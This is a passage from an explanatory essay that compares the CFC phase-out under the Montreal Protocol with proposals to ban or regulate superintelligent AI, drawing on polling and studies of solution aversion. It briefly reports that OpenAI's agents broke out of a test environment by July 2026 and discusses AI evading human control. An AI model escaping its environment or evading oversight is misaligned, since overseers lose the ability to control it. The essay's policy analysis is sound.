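If companies already had good replacements in 1987, the lesson for other technologies would be to invent a substitute before restricting them. Dialogue Earth argues that technology made the treaty possible. DuPont had identified the chemical HFC-134a as a replacement by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Sunstein also thinks progress on substitutes helped change the industry's position. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, believed instead that the treaty pushed companies to do what they had recently considered impossible.

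Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested these claims by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. Both were rare before 1987 and then increased steeply. To check that this did not just reflect a general growth in chemical research, Dugoua compared the substitutes with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to this group, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent. Another method, which weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

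Dugoua found that patenting of substitutes rose gradually over several years after the treaty. European companies had suspected the Americans of secretly developing substitutes, but in that case the Americans would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable. Chemists had known about many of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out whether they were poisonous, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to redesign equipment to use them.

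These results can't separate the treaty's effect from those of the ozone hole and the alarming 1988 report, because all three made stricter rules more likely. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont restarted its research in 1986, before there was a treaty. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped when regulation looked unlikely. The company's history therefore supports the idea that the *prospect* of restriction produced the investment.

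Benedick seems to have been mostly right, but governments knew roughly which molecules might work when they set the deadline, even though nobody could yet buy HFC-134a for a car's air conditioner. Once the deadline existed, some customers found alternatives that DuPont hadn't planned for. Electronics companies, for example, began to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed the manufacturing process so the boards didn't need cleaning.

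### A substitute with risks of its own

The replacements for CFCs were also harmful. HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. HFCs don't damage it directly, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner reports that industry and officials wanted replacements quickly and largely ignored warnings that both might need restrictions later.

By 2016, global HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. Governments then added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut them by 80 to 85 percent, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. A draft of UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says 173 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment, and that HFC production and use peaked in 2023. Countries are also still phasing out HCFCs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

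Replacing CFCs was still worthwhile because they also warm the climate. But a government that approves a substitute in a hurry may have to restrict it later, after another industry has come to depend on it.

### Disliking the remedy

A more appealing remedy may also make people more willing to believe the danger is real. *Solution aversion* means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014), with three studies on environmental science and one on crime.

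In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about global warming from the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. Some also read that the remedy was government regulation, while others read that the United States could profit by leading the world in green technology. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that 17 percent of Republicans agreed with the scientists when the remedy was regulation, compared with 64 percent when it was green technology. About 80 percent of Democrats agreed in both cases.

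In the crime study, people who supported gun control showed a similar bias. They rated violence by intruders as a less serious problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell told VICE News that the effect depends on a person's ideology, regardless of party.

A difference of 47 percentage points is very large for a few lines about policy. Some Republicans may have said they disagreed with the science to express opposition to the regulation. Others may have suspected, not irrationally, that people who want more regulation have a motive to exaggerate. So the experiment shows that the remedy changed people's answers, but not how much it changed their private beliefs about the climate.

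In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four more experiments and also found that when an issue comes with a remedy that suits one side, that side tends to think the issue matters more, while the other side tends to think it matters less. These experiments extend the original result but are not an independent check on it, because two of the three researchers also ran the first studies.

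Solution aversion could help explain why American conservatives worry less than liberals about AI ending humanity, since the best-known proposal for a ban comes from Bernie Sanders. But Donald Trump, who called the danger a hoax, may also have influenced them. The experiments suggest that campaigners should be careful about which remedy they mention first, because a listener who hears about a new government department before hearing about the danger may decide that the danger isn't real.

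### What people could have instead of superintelligence

Some proposals call for safer kinds of AI instead of superintelligence, such as narrow systems for particular jobs in medicine and science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers develop drugs, but it can't write an email or run a company. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for AI "tools" and against systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and the power to act alone.

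Another idea is AI that advises but does not act. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. It could suggest a treatment for a disease, and people would decide whether to test it. It could also check whether another AI system's planned action was likely to cause harm.

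A ban on superintelligence alone would leave nearly all existing AI in place. Andrea Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI, which has drafted bills for Britain and the United States that would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that AI in general is vital for science, defence and the economy, and argues that slowing all AI down would only postpone the danger. Miotti wants countries with such bans to use deterrence and their control over advanced chips to stop others from building superintelligence.

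Safety standards are an alternative to the ban rather than to the technology, because companies that met them could still build more powerful systems. Standards would take less away from people who want superintelligence, but they would protect the public only if they worked.

Most people would have to change even less under these alternatives than they did when CFCs were replaced. They could keep their current chatbots and perhaps get new medicines as well. The companies are harder to satisfy. DuPont supported restrictions partly because it expected to sell the substitutes at a higher profit. An AI company that hopes to automate most work would probably earn much less from a system that only gives advice, and its competitors might earn more from the narrow systems.

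### Can governments separate narrow AI from general AI?

Inspectors can identify a CFC from its chemical formula, but they have no comparable test for superintelligence. Miotti describes it as autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that "no human can control". A company can't be sure whether a system fits this description until it has built it, and by then it may be too late. A general-purpose model can help a doctor, write software and plan a cyberattack, so removing its dangerous abilities might also remove some useful ones.

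Advisory systems may not stay advisory, either, because a programmer can connect one to software that carries out its suggestions. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI tools would tend to become agents, because systems that can act and gather their own information are more useful and learn better. A company that kept its AI as an adviser could therefore lose customers to one that let its AI act.

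Supporters of these proposals reply that laws often draw workable lines through things that vary by degree, as speed limits do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. AlphaFold is clearly narrow, and a system that can do almost any job without supervision is clearly general, so officials could act on those cases while they argued about the rest.

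A limit on computation becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable AI with less of it. Governments could instead ban particular abilities that might lead to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposed prohibiting AI that improves other AI or breaks out of its environment. Tests for such abilities are more closely tied to the danger, but OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test by July 2026, so this rule would also affect systems that companies already have. A safer rule therefore leaves fewer other AI systems able to carry on as before.

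The line could start crude and improve, as the list of chemicals in the Montreal Protocol did. That worked for HFCs because their harm builds up over decades, which gave governments time to correct the mistake. If one superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, governments might not get the chance to correct a mistake.

Narrow AI systems can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that they had taken a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Tools like this would still need rules even if superintelligence were banned.

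### What voters choose when they have an alternative

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between approaches to regulating AI. The table gives the results, including those for data centres.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
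| Ban local data centres or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Allow local data centres with AI safeguards or ban them | 47% | 38% |

The proposed ban went further than Miotti's. It would have banned building any AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Most voters still preferred the ban to no regulation, and Republicans did so by 56 to 24 percent.

The wording made standards attractive. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the standards would require companies to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or "evading human control". The question didn't mention any cost or the possibility that the safeguards would fail. People therefore compared a ban with standards that seemed to deal with the danger while letting AI improve. The option of no regulation would have put all responsibility for illegal uses on the user, which makes it sound rather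 favourable to the companies.

The institute campaigns for safety standards, so it benefits from a poll that found more support for them than for either a ban or no regulation. It published the full questions, so readers can see the problem with the wording, but the sample came from people who had signed up for online surveys. The large gaps in support are unlikely to be due to chance, though different descriptions of the options could easily have changed them.

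The same voters were much stricter when they had no milder option. In the poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. This is close to the conditional ban that only 21 percent chose over standards, although it would apply only to more capable AI. Many people who chose standards may have thought standards would keep AI under control, and might want a ban if they learned otherwise.

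One study gives some support to the idea that people want safety but are flexible about how to get it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let Lundgren and Tallberg measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

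People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, roughly 56 percent compared with 44. That effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it could have been due to chance. People with more education, higher incomes and professional or managerial jobs also gave safety less weight, which may matter because they tend to have more influence on policy.

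Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences, so there was little sign that people rejected regulation because it clashed with their politics. But none of the proposals was a ban, and none offered a safer kind of AI in place of a dangerous one, so the study can't show whether a substitute would make people accept a stricter rule.

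### Does a milder option weaken support for a ban?

In the American poll, support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 percent when it was standards. So at least 42 percent of the voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over standards. For most of them, a ban was probably a second choice, better than no regulation but worse than rules that sounded sufficient.

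The AI Policy Institute similarly found that support for a local data centre ban fell by 19 points when people could choose data centres with AI safeguards instead. Those safeguards included job retraining and protection against extreme risks, but not lower electricity bills or less noise. In November's ballot measures, voters could only accept or reject each measure, and they restricted data centres almost everywhere. A company that wants to avoid a ban has a good reason to get a milder measure onto the ballot first.

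In experiments on climate policy, offering an easy remedy can reduce support for a harder one. In 2019 the behavioural researchers David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on carbon taxes. People were less likely to support a tax if they could also support a plan to enrol households in green energy automatically. The plan would have done much less for the climate, but it seemed to offer an inexpensive way to address the problem. Telling people how little the plan would achieve removed its effect on support for the tax without making the plan less popular.

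Learning about an alternative does not always make people less willing to offset carbon emissions. In a German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, people who learned about cooling the planet with reflective particles gave up more money for offsets than people who had not. Hearing about such a drastic remedy may have made climate change seem more serious.

One mild restriction on CFCs stalled further action, but another led to a complete phase-out. After the 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans, the public stopped paying attention while other uses kept growing. The ban gave companies no reason to develop replacements for refrigeration, where they needed them most. The 1987 treaty was also a compromise, but it limited the total amount of CFCs, so every industry that used them had to look for alternatives. Dugoua argues that the resulting research made the next round of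 cuts cheaper and therefore easier to agree on.

The treaty also gave some companies a reason to want stricter rules. Once DuPont had decided to leave the CFC business, it didn't want competitors to keep selling the old product. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas set out the company's case for faster ratification and an immediate review of whether the treaty went far enough. The worsening scientific evidence also mattered, so the treaty's design wasn't the only cause.

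An AI law that only makes companies publish their safety plans resembles the spray-can ban more than the treaty. It might satisfy the public without giving anyone much reason to develop a safer kind of AI. A law that blocked more powerful systems until developers could show the systems were controllable would give companies that reason, and any company that succeeded would want the same rule for its rivals.
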